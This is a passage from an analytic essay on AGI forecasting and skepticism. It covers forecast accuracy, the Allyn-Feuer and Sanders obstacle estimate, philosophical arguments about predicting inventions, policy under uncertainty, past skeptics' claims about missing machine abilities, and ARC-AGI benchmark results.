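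The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Neither individual forecasters nor the median of all forecasts beat a rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions was also not associated with any particular view about risks by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore can't yet use short-term scores to determine whose long-range forecasts to trust.

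Self-driving cars are the best-known case of excessive optimism about AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) recall in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that several major car companies were saying in 2016 that cars able to drive without human help in at least some areas would be on the market by 2021. Allyn-Feuer disagreed at the time because cars can meet many unusual situations on the road. Waymo did open a small driverless taxi service around Phoenix in 2020, but the carmakers missed their date. Like hydrogen plants, self-driving cars have to work reliably and cheaply in the physical world, which a benchmark doesn't test.

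A forecast made in January 2026 was again too low. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November figure was about a working week, well above her first forecast and well below her second. She may have overcorrected, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then.

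The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar experience when it surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters between 20 April and 11 May. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected the 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

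The panel's long-range forecasts are much more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

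The panel's recent underestimates are some reason to suspect that these dates are too late. But those forecasts covered software skills over a few months, whereas AGI on this definition requires reliable work in every office profession.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence have also moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). In one large survey, the median date AI researchers gave for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. Their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, nearly seventy years later, which suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. None of these dates has arrived, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of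 forecasts that can be checked against outcomes among the field's main weaknesses.

### Ten obstacles and a chance of 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer's essay with Ted Sanders, which mentions self-driving cars, is one of the most detailed skeptical forecasts of AGI. Allyn-Feuer directs AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders is a research engineer at OpenAI. They entered the essay in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. They count as weak skeptics because they look twenty years ahead and put a number on their forecast, and they think AGI is likely eventually.

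Their target is "transformative AGI", which must do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and be in use on a large scale by 2043. It includes physical work, so a machine could meet the usual definition of AGI and still fall short of it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the chance of clearing each of ten obstacles, assuming success on the ones before it:

| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance |
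|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
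| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

Only the 16% looks extreme, but the ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%, the same product as if all ten were 58%. If all ten were 80%, the product would be 11%, and if all were 90%, it would be 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, but they defend the method because all ten things have to happen.

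Multiplying the chances of each step is valid only if each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, AI research goes well and each of five technical steps has a 90% chance of success. In the other, it goes badly and each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. But the chance that all five succeed is about 30%, because success at one step is strong evidence that research is going well. After the first step succeeds, the second has an 82% chance, and the chance approaches 90% for later steps.

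Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they have allowed for this. They assume, for example, that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than ours does. They also think it would face more regulation and a greater risk of war, which lowers some of their estimates. But their 46% estimate for chips and electricity still looks low. They write that production would be easy if AGI needed little hardware and nearly impossible if it needed a great deal. If AGI already costs under $25 an hour to run, it probably needs fairly little.

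Events since 2023 suggest the first three factors were too low as well. AI systems now complete some programming tasks that take people a week. Companies train them by trial and error on many problems at once, which gives them years of practice in a short time, at least where a computer can check the result. Skills that depend on feedback from customers or patients are harder to practise this way.

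The 16% for running costs started from an estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. A leading AI chip of 2023 performed about 10^15, so matching one brain would have taken at least 100,000 chips. To allow for a large error, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between 1/10,000 and 10,000 times the brain's computation. Today's coding agents each use far fewer than 100,000 chips, so programming seems to need an amount near the bottom of that range, though other kinds of work may need more.

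So far, no war, pandemic, depression or law has stopped AI progress, but this is weak evidence about the last five factors, which together give a 38% chance of avoiding derailment until 2043. If the risk of derailment were spread evenly over the period, there would still have been an 84% chance of avoiding it for the first three and a half years.

Even if the first three factors were 100%, the product would be only 10%, so most of the remaining disagreement is about robots, factories and politics. Also raising the factor for chips and electricity to 90% would bring the product to 20%. The essay was written to refute the contest judges' estimates, but 20% is within their range of about 10% to 45%.

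## Can future inventions be predicted at all, and should planners try?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance that someone would invent the algorithms for transformative AGI by 2043. Some thinkers hold that nobody can predict an invention, which would make this estimate meaningless. Their arguments show that nobody can fully describe a discovery before someone makes it, but people can still estimate how likely it is by a given date. Such an estimate may be too rough to justify an expensive policy.

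### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By historicism he meant the view that social science should predict history by discovering its laws or trends. Marx was one of his main targets. The argument has five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
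2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So no theory of history can support predictions in the way that theoretical physics does.
5. So the historicists' main aim is misconceived.

Most of the argument depends on step 2, which Popper defends by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* uses the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 and no longer a future discovery.

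Popper admitted that this was not a proof. Elsewhere he gave a more formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The predictor can learn what it will conclude tomorrow only by doing the work that leads to that conclusion, and by then it already has the result. Popper thought the same was true of a society whose members predict one another.

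*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates step 3 with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because resources were finite and the population kept growing. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about producing food and controlling population.

Popper ruled out predicting social events only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. An economist can still make conditional predictions, such as the effect of a tax cut over the next year. Popper's argument does cover AGI, since creating it probably still requires a new discovery.

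But his argument gives no reason to stop forecasting at ten years, since nobody knows next week's discoveries any more than those of 2060. A skeptic who accepts short-range forecasts but rejects long-range ones has to make the weaker claim that more discoveries will intervene over a longer period. That is true, but it means that forecasts become gradually less certain as their range increases, not that they become meaningless at a particular point.

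The argument also counts against people who predict that an obstacle will last. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, after reading about the speech in a newspaper, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

### Trends and laws

Popper had another argument, which applies more directly to Kurzweil. He distinguished scientific laws, which hold wherever their conditions are met, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions that produced them. His example was population growth, which might continue for thousands of years and then change within a decade. He published this more than ten years before world population stopped following von Foerster's hyperbola.

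The historian Henry Adams made the mistake Popper had in mind, treating a trend as a law. As Fisher and Severini recount, Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling, proposed a "Law of Acceleration", and extended it to human thought. By 1909 he expected progress to become a vertical line by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is also a trend, because it holds only as long as new methods keep replacing old ones.

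According to Popper, astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated from outside influences, stable and repetitive (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*), but modern society has none of these properties.

According to an essay in Mises Wire, some defenders of Marx reply that he only pointed to tendencies, which need not prevail. Weak transformationalists can likewise say that they only describe tendencies in AI. Bostrom's forecast depends on present trends continuing, so Popper's attack on historical destiny weakens that forecast much less than it weakens Kurzweil's.

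### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated step 2 with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody will invent it in the future. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict a radically new concept.

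The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists three further sources of unpredictability in human affairs. People can't predict some of their own future decisions. Social life resembles a game in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. And small accidents can have large effects. AI forecasters face all three. For example, rival companies respond to one another and hide their plans.

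MacIntyre still thought that people could make modest predictions and needed them to plan their lives. He was attacking managers and officials who claimed authority from supposed laws of human behaviour.

MacIntyre had gone further in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), where he argued that scientific explanation in the social sciences is bound to fail because their subject matter isn't predictable enough. Paula Morrison, in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?* (1972), rejected this and pointed out that it would rule out social science altogether. Charles Taylor, in *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972), agreed with much of the argument but thought it didn't need to appeal to unpredictability. He said many human events are hard to predict because they partly consist of how people interpret themselves. Forecasts can change those interpretations, for instance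 when a government reads that it is in an AI race and starts behaving as if it were.

### Forecasting a discovery without making it

In MacIntyre's story, the forecaster can't state his prediction without the concept of a wheel. Many discoveries are different, because people can describe the problem long before they can solve it. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his last theorem around 1637, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994. A mathematician in 1980 could have predicted a proof by 2000 without knowing any of its steps. Even the Stone Age forecaster could have predicted, without inventing anything, that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads within ten years.

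AGI is more like Fermat's theorem, which was stated long before it was proved, than like the wheel. Human abilities already exist, so a forecaster can list the tasks a machine would have to do without knowing how it would do them. By MacIntyre's argument, though, no one can describe a missing algorithm in advance or name the wholly new kinds of things AGI might invent.

Forecasters who don't know what a discovery will be can also still assign a probability to when it will be made. Suppose a thief tries the 1,000 combinations of a three-digit lock in random order, one per second. An observer who doesn't know the combination can still work out that the lock has a 50% chance of opening within 500 seconds and a 100% chance of opening within 1,000.

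Unlike a researcher, however, the thief knows how many combinations there are and that one of them works. The physicist David Deutsch makes a similar point in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he defines a prediction as a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy as a claim to know what nobody can know yet.

The astronomer Martin Rees estimated that civilization has only about an even chance of surviving this century. Deutsch contrasts this estimate with Russian roulette, in which the player knows all the possible outcomes and can calculate their probabilities. The fate of civilization depends on knowledge that has not yet been created, so according to Deutsch nobody knows the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities.

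He nevertheless argued in *Creative Blocks* (2012), an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, that AGI must be possible, because a computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including those in a brain. By his own distinction, that claim counts as a prediction, but giving a date for AGI would be prophecy.

Deutsch is right that we can't calculate the odds of future inventions as we can for roulette, but many useful probabilities are less exact than that and still better than total ignorance. A drug company doesn't know what its trials of a new medicine will reveal, but it can plan around the fact that roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. Forecasts of nuclear proliferation also beat simple baselines over 25 years, although the outcomes depended on future decisions and technical work.

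### What does a probability mean without a precedent?

The drug company is using a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that the rate of an outcome among them can serve as an estimate for the new case. There are no past cases of AGI, so a forecaster has to choose a broader class, and that choice can determine the estimate.

A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much. It assumes that an event has the same unknown chance of happening each year, and that before there was any evidence, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally plausible. If the event has failed to happen for m years, its probability of happening in the next n years is

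n / (m + n + 1)

Researchers founded AI as a field in 1956, so by the end of 2026 they have gone 70 years without producing AGI. The rule gives a 10/81 chance, or 12%, that they will produce it in the next ten years. Someone who thinks the serious attempt began in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, would count 14 years and get 10/25, or 40%.

The result also depends on the starting assumption. Laplace's rule gives the event a 50% chance in the first year, which is far too high for an ambitious new field. Changing that to 1 in 300 while still counting from 1956 gives 10/379, or about 3%. Tom Davidson used a more careful version in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy and estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He deliberately left out most of the evidence about what AI systems could do, so his figure is a starting point for people to adjust.

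Other forecasters use a probability to mean a degree of belief. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance by 2036 should be willing to pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by then. This gives the number a clear meaning even for an event that can happen only once. The forecaster's probabilities must also be consistent, so AGI can't have a higher chance by 2036 than by 2040.

Consistency is a weak requirement, though, since a person can be consistent whether they put the probability at 2% or 80%. Choosing between those estimates requires evidence about AI, or a record of how each forecaster did on similar questions. So the claim that these forecasts are meaningless fails, but a forecast can be meaningful and still too inaccurate to use.

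### Vinge's prediction horizon

Transformationalists also appeal to unpredictability. According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge said in 1983 that the technical route to the Singularity "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important", because the Singularity's arrival was more certain than how it would come about. In 1993, he defined the Singularity as the point where human models of the future stop working. Sandberg calls this definition the "prediction horizon", one of nine meanings of "Singularity" that he found.

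Vinge claimed to know roughly when the Singularity would come, but not how it would come or what would follow. These claims are consistent, and Popper's argument supports the last two. But the limit on predicting what follows makes it hard to be confident that the result will be wonderful or disastrous. Anyone who forecasts either outcome needs some reason to think that at least part of what follows is predictable.

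### Narayanan and Kapoor on probabilities and policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They accept that firm evidence might come too late. But they write that governments have to set priorities and don't, for example, worry much about extinction by alien invasion.

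Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past car accidents, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI closely enough. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids with physical models, but nobody has an equally good theory of how AI and society will develop. The third way is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think looks more scientific than it is when expressed as a number.

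Forecasters also disagree. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Superforecasters have a good record on other questions, but that doesn't settle who is right, because skill at forecasting common events may not carry over to rare ones.

Testing people's forecasts of rare events directly would take a very long record. If 100 unrelated disasters each have a 1% chance of happening, there is still a 37% chance that none of them does. In that case, a forecaster who gave each one a 0.1% chance would score better than one who gave the correct 1%.

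This is a strong argument against treating 3% as a measurement, but a much weaker one against forecasts of when AI will be able to do particular kinds of work. Those forecasts concern events that many forecasters consider likely, and people can check intermediate results every few months.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies without relying on probabilities of catastrophe. The policies should make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call their approach resilience, which means taking steps in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong, such as reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. They oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few companies, partly because society would then depend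 on those companies never failing.

Resilience is attractive because much of it is useful whatever happens. But it works best when early failures are small enough to learn from, and nobody can recover from a permanent disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest in their 2024 essay that restricting AI would probably increase the danger of catastrophe. They may be right, but their claim deserves the same caution as the estimates they criticize, because it is also a judgement about an uncertain future.

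Their approach also depends partly on their own long-range forecast that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Later in 2025 they published a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed a strong form of AGI in the near future. They also agreed that AI companies should be more open and that governments should get better at tracking AI. People with very different forecasts can thus support the same policies, though their disagreement about dates still matters for more drastic measures.

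### How much accuracy does a decision need?

Suppose that preparing for AGI costs C, that being unprepared would cause a loss of L, and that preparation would prevent the whole loss. If p is the probability that AGI arrives in the period, preparing is worthwhile on average when

p × L > C

or when p is greater than C/L. A measure that costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion is worthwhile at any probability above 1%. The three results from Laplace's rule and its variant (3%, 12% and 40%) would all justify it, so the planner doesn't need to choose between them. A measure that costs $30 billion needs a probability above 30%, and then the choice of reference class decides everything.

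Rough forecasts can therefore be good enough to justify cheap precautions but not expensive ones, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The formula also shows why they worry about arguments from extinction. If the loss L is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any cost, even that of preparing for an alien invasion. To avoid this, a planner has to cap the loss used in the calculation or ignore probabilities that have no evidence behind them.

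Greater uncertainty about when AGI will arrive can make an early arrival more likely, though skeptics sometimes treat uncertainty as a reason to assume that AGI is far away. For example, a forecaster whose dates follow a bell curve centred on 2050, with a standard deviation of 5 years, gives AGI only a 0.1% chance of arriving by 2035. A less certain forecaster, with the same central date but a standard deviation of 15 years, gives it a 16% chance.

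The second forecaster also gives more weight to dates after 2065. For planning, however, a government that prepares five years too late may be unable to repair the damage, whereas preparing thirty years too early wastes money. A skeptic can still object that the bell curve assumes AGI will arrive at some point. Ignorance alone doesn't make an event likely. If it did, the case of the aliens would be just as urgent. With AI, the evidence for an early arrival comes from progress on the tasks in question.

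A government that decides to wait is still relying on a forecast. Suppose it would need five years to pass a law, hire inspectors and train them, and it decides to revisit the matter in five years. Its plan will work only if AGI is at least ten years away. It may have good reasons to accept the risk that AGI arrives sooner, since rules written too early can fit the eventual technology badly.

An economist like Acemoglu can decline to look beyond ten years, but planners who build power stations or train doctors have to make assumptions about later decades, whether or not they write them down.

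### Who bears the burden of proof?

Fisher and Severini argue that transformationalists, who say that AGI is coming, bear a heavy burden of proof because they must defend an answer to each of three questions, about non-biological intelligence, time frames and the path of growth. Strong transformationalists must be certain of all three answers, a certainty that Fisher and Severini consider closer to faith than to science. They think the weaker version could be defended.

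The skeptics are right that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable, which would take far more support than showing that it is likely. But they ask too much of weaker forecasts, which require neither exponential growth nor agreement on what intelligence is. A skeptic who says that AGI won't arrive before 2050 must also support that claim. Only someone who gives no probability has nothing to support, and that person can't tell a planner what to do.

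In practice, the burden of proof usually depends on which mistake is worse. Criminal courts place it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so serious, and drug regulators place it on the manufacturer because an unsafe medicine can kill people. By the same reasoning, a government might ask for little evidence before requiring companies to report accidents, but much more before banning a technology.

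### Can the forecast bring about the event?

Fisher and Severini also worry about what happens when powerful people believe that AGI is inevitable. Each company or government tries to be first and its rivals speed up in response, which intensifies the competition that Vinge described. Fisher and Severini write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They hope that admitting how uncertain AGI is would give governments and others more freedom to decide how AI develops.

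Moore's law continued to hold partly because chipmakers used it to plan their research, expecting competitors to keep pace with it.

Doubt that artificial general intelligence is inevitable might not slow an AI race much. A company that sees a 20% chance of a trillion-dollar prize has reason to spend up to $200 billion pursuing it. Weak transformationalists would therefore race too, and a weak skeptic might join them if the prize seemed big enough.

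Forecasts can also help prevent what they describe. McDonough observes that when Marx published his account of capitalism's weaknesses, he told capitalists what they had to change to avoid a revolution. A forecast of dangerous AI could likewise lead governments to impose controls that keep it from coming true. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the rivals can trust one another to slow down, which can't be determined from the forecast alone.

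Belief can't make an impossible technology work, as centuries of alchemy showed. But if AGI is feasible, a race to build it brings more money and researchers to the problem. A skeptic who accepts Fisher and Severini's account of the race should therefore expect AGI somewhat sooner than one who rejects it.

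## Which abilities did earlier skeptics say machines would lack?

Earlier skeptics mostly said that machines would lack common sense, language, creativity and the ability to adapt to unfamiliar problems. By late 2026, AI systems could do most of the specific things these skeptics listed, although they were still clearly weak at handling objects. Some philosophers also denied that a program could understand anything or be conscious, but lacking understanding or consciousness in their sense would not limit which tasks a machine can do.

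### What an argument from an obstacle has to show

An obstacle is an ability, resource or method that somebody says is missing and that AGI needs. If the obstacle is an ability, a skeptic who wants to conclude that AGI is far away has to show three things:

1. AGI needs the ability.
2. Present systems lack it.
3. No system will gain it before a given date.

The third step is a forecast, so strong skeptics can't consistently take it. Without that step, the argument shows only that AGI does not exist yet. Weak skeptics can make such a forecast, but they need a reason to think machines will continue to lack the ability.

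An undated LessWrong page on AGI skepticism quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who doubted that AGI would arrive "in the next couple of centuries" because life and intelligence are so complex. Complexity may explain why nobody had built AGI by then, but it doesn't show whether building it would take twenty years or two hundred. By 2023 Hofstadter had said publicly that the speed of progress had shaken his beliefs.

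A skeptic can avoid naming a date by arguing that machines will never have a particular ability. This is the boldest kind of forecast, because a single success at any time would refute it.

### Boden's list

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, thought AGI was possible in principle, because the mind works by scientific principles that computers could conceivably simulate, but she doubted that anyone would build it. Her book *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016), reissued in 2018 as *Artificial Intelligence: A Very Short Introduction*, covers the main difficulties she saw: relevance, common sense, language, creativity and emotion. In *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness*, a 2016 Oxford University Press interview, she said that human-level AI would require "a complete theoretical understanding of all aspects of human psychology".

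Companies have since trained language models to write and program without a complete theory of language, let alone of all human psychology. Other abilities may need more theory, but the lack of a complete theory is no longer a good reason to expect failure.

In 2018 Boden told the British Academy Review that programs "don't understand language at all". She said they used canned phrases or statistics about which words tend to appear together. She also doubted that any system could see what was special about the goal David Beckham scored from his own half in 1996, or put it into words. This was a reasonable description of AI in 2018. Today's leading models can hold long conversations, and some can write fluent prose about a video. A fair repeat of Boden's football test would need an obscure match, because the internet text used to train models includes many accounts of Beckham's goal.

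Boden knew of no program that wrote good poetry. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found in 2024 that ordinary readers rated ChatGPT's imitations of famous poets above the poets' own work, perhaps because the imitations were easier to follow. Popularity with people who rarely read poetry is weak evidence of quality, so whether machines can now write good poetry depends on who judges.

She liked to illustrate common sense with a puzzle about picking blackberries. If a young man can pick 30 pounds in a day and a young woman can pick 20, how much will they pick on a trip together? She said an AI would answer 50, while an adult would smile and guess considerably less. She also thought AI could not understand her granddaughter's joke, a pun on "knickers" and a slang word for thieves. In 2022 Google published examples of its language model PaLM explaining jokes, including puns.

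Boden also said in 2016 that AI was nowhere near a single system that combined vision, language, learning, creativity and motor control, and that most researchers had given up on building one. Leading models now combine most of these, but motor control lags. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a test from November 2026 in which nine models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of its 100 attempts. It got full marks for playing a toy piano, but no model put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes in the rack.

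Some of the difficulty comes from the software between the model and the robot. In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra tried to stand three bottles upright using physical robot arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls, and in all 10 with controls that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once.

Boden divided emotion into feelings, which nobody can explain, and a function, which is to decide between conflicting goals. A program called MINDER modelled this function by simulating a nursemaid who had only two hands to feed several babies and keep them out of ditches. Boden thought machines could in principle perform the function, though existing models were shallow. AGI would need the function but not necessarily the feelings. An AI agent that finishes a week's worth of programming also has to decide what to do first, and it can do this without a separate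 model of anxiety.

### The frame problem

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. They wanted machines to reason about actions using formal logic, and found that a machine given only what an action changes cannot infer what stays the same.

Suppose a household robot has stored the facts that a cup is on the table, the kettle is full and the cat is asleep. After the robot moves the cup to the sink, a person would assume the kettle is still full, but a logic program can't conclude this without a rule saying that moving a cup doesn't empty a kettle. It needs another rule for the cat, and so on for every combination of an action and a fact. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, it could need 100,000 rules, nearly all of them saying that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

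A rule that moving an object changes nothing else would be wrong, because moving a cup to the sink also moves any spoon in it.

By the early 1990s, logicians had a workable solution. Raymond Reiter wrote one rule for each fact instead of one for each combination. For example, the cup is on the table after an action if the action put it there, or if it was there already and the action did not remove it. The robot would need about 1,000 such rules.

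Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett used the same name for the broader problem of how a thinker knows which of its beliefs matter. Suppose a guest phones to say she will be an hour late. Her host waits to boil the kettle, still takes the cake out of the oven on time, and doesn't think about the price of stamps. If a robot checked every one of its beliefs for relevance, it might still be checking when she arrived. To skip the irrelevant ones, it would seem to need to know they were irrelevant before looking at them.

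Language models avoid this difficulty in most ordinary situations because they do not store their knowledge as a list of sentences to check one by one. Training adjusts how strongly each part of a text affects how the model processes the rest, so the model usually picks up on what matters without an explicit search.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants. He had thought that models no longer failed in this way, which suggests that earlier models did better and that not all language models have this weakness.

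### Understanding and consciousness

Searle's argument that running a program is not enough to produce a mind rests on a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a large rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes out other shapes, which are excellent answers in Chinese. The people outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man understands none of it. Searle says a computer is in the same position, because it too only manipulates symbols according to rules.

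A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the man memorized the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle's opponents say the man would then contain a second system that does understand it.

Searle's argument allows for machines that match people at every task, so a forecast of AGI could be right whether or not he is. His argument therefore doesn't identify an obstacle to AGI. Boden's claim that programs don't understand language was more useful, because she tied it to things they couldn't do.

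McGinn argued in 1989 that human minds may be unable to form the concepts needed to explain how a brain produces consciousness, much as a rat can't form the concepts of algebra. He still thought consciousness was a natural phenomenon.

This would delay AGI only if a machine had to be conscious to do human work and engineers had to understand consciousness to produce it. Nobody has established the first condition, and the second is doubtful because conscious brains evolved without anyone understanding consciousness. Both philosophers' arguments matter a great deal to whether people could wrong a machine, but they provide very little evidence about what it can do.

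### Is a mind too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is mathematically impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in steps, of which these are the most important:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
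3. Such an emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
4. No mathematical model can predict a complex system well enough.
5. So AGI is impossible.

They define a complex system as one whose behaviour depends on its long history and which can't be averaged over time without losing essential information. They add that even an approximate model fails, because its errors grow exponentially.

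Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, disputes steps 2 and 4. He argues that an emulation copies how a system works inside, but AGI needs only to produce results within the range of human ability and could do so by a different method. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people still don't understand feathers but can fly.

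Rapaport objects to step 4 on the grounds that Landgrebe and Smith show only that known methods fail, then conclude that every possible method must fail. Mathematicians have proved that some things are impossible, for instance that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the possibility that someone might invent new mathematics.

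They also demand more accuracy from machines than people have. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers have accidents, and Rapaport would ask whether the cars have fewer serious ones. He adds that every useful model leaves things out, and that a mind that took in everything could not act.

Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that errors grow exponentially, this would matter less than they think. Weather forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year, yet their simulations produce realistic weather. Similarly, a machine doesn't have to predict what someone will say to give a sensible answer once they've said it.

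One of their claims was specific enough to test. They wrote that nobody could "even begin to collect" the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation taken as a whole. The book went on sale in 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2023 Rapaport thought ChatGPT arguably did what they had called impossible, though he denied that it understood what it said.

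Rapaport listed abilities that the language models of 2023 only appeared to have, including memory, reasoning and planning. He regarded these gaps as research problems and never claimed that they would last. That was wise, because results on the ARC-AGI tests have since provided good evidence of reasoning and planning.

### ARC-AGI and adapting to new problems

In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills instead of by how good it already is at a task. His first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle uses a different rule, so memorized answers are useless. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

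ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the first test that May and 3% on the second, whose designers treat anything below 5% as noise. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the second test.

The organizers also hold a contest for systems that run offline. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the results released on 4 December, and the best scored 91.25%. The winning score a year earlier was 24%.

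ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small computer games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. So the foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person finishes them all.

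The score also depends on how many actions a player takes:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a typical successful person needed and a is the number the AI took, with h/a capped at 1.15. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, so a model that matched people on the easy first level of every five-level game and then got stuck would score only 6.7%. Leading models scored 0.5% or less in March, so they were failing at nearly everything, including many of the first levels. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two newer models did no better.

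| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
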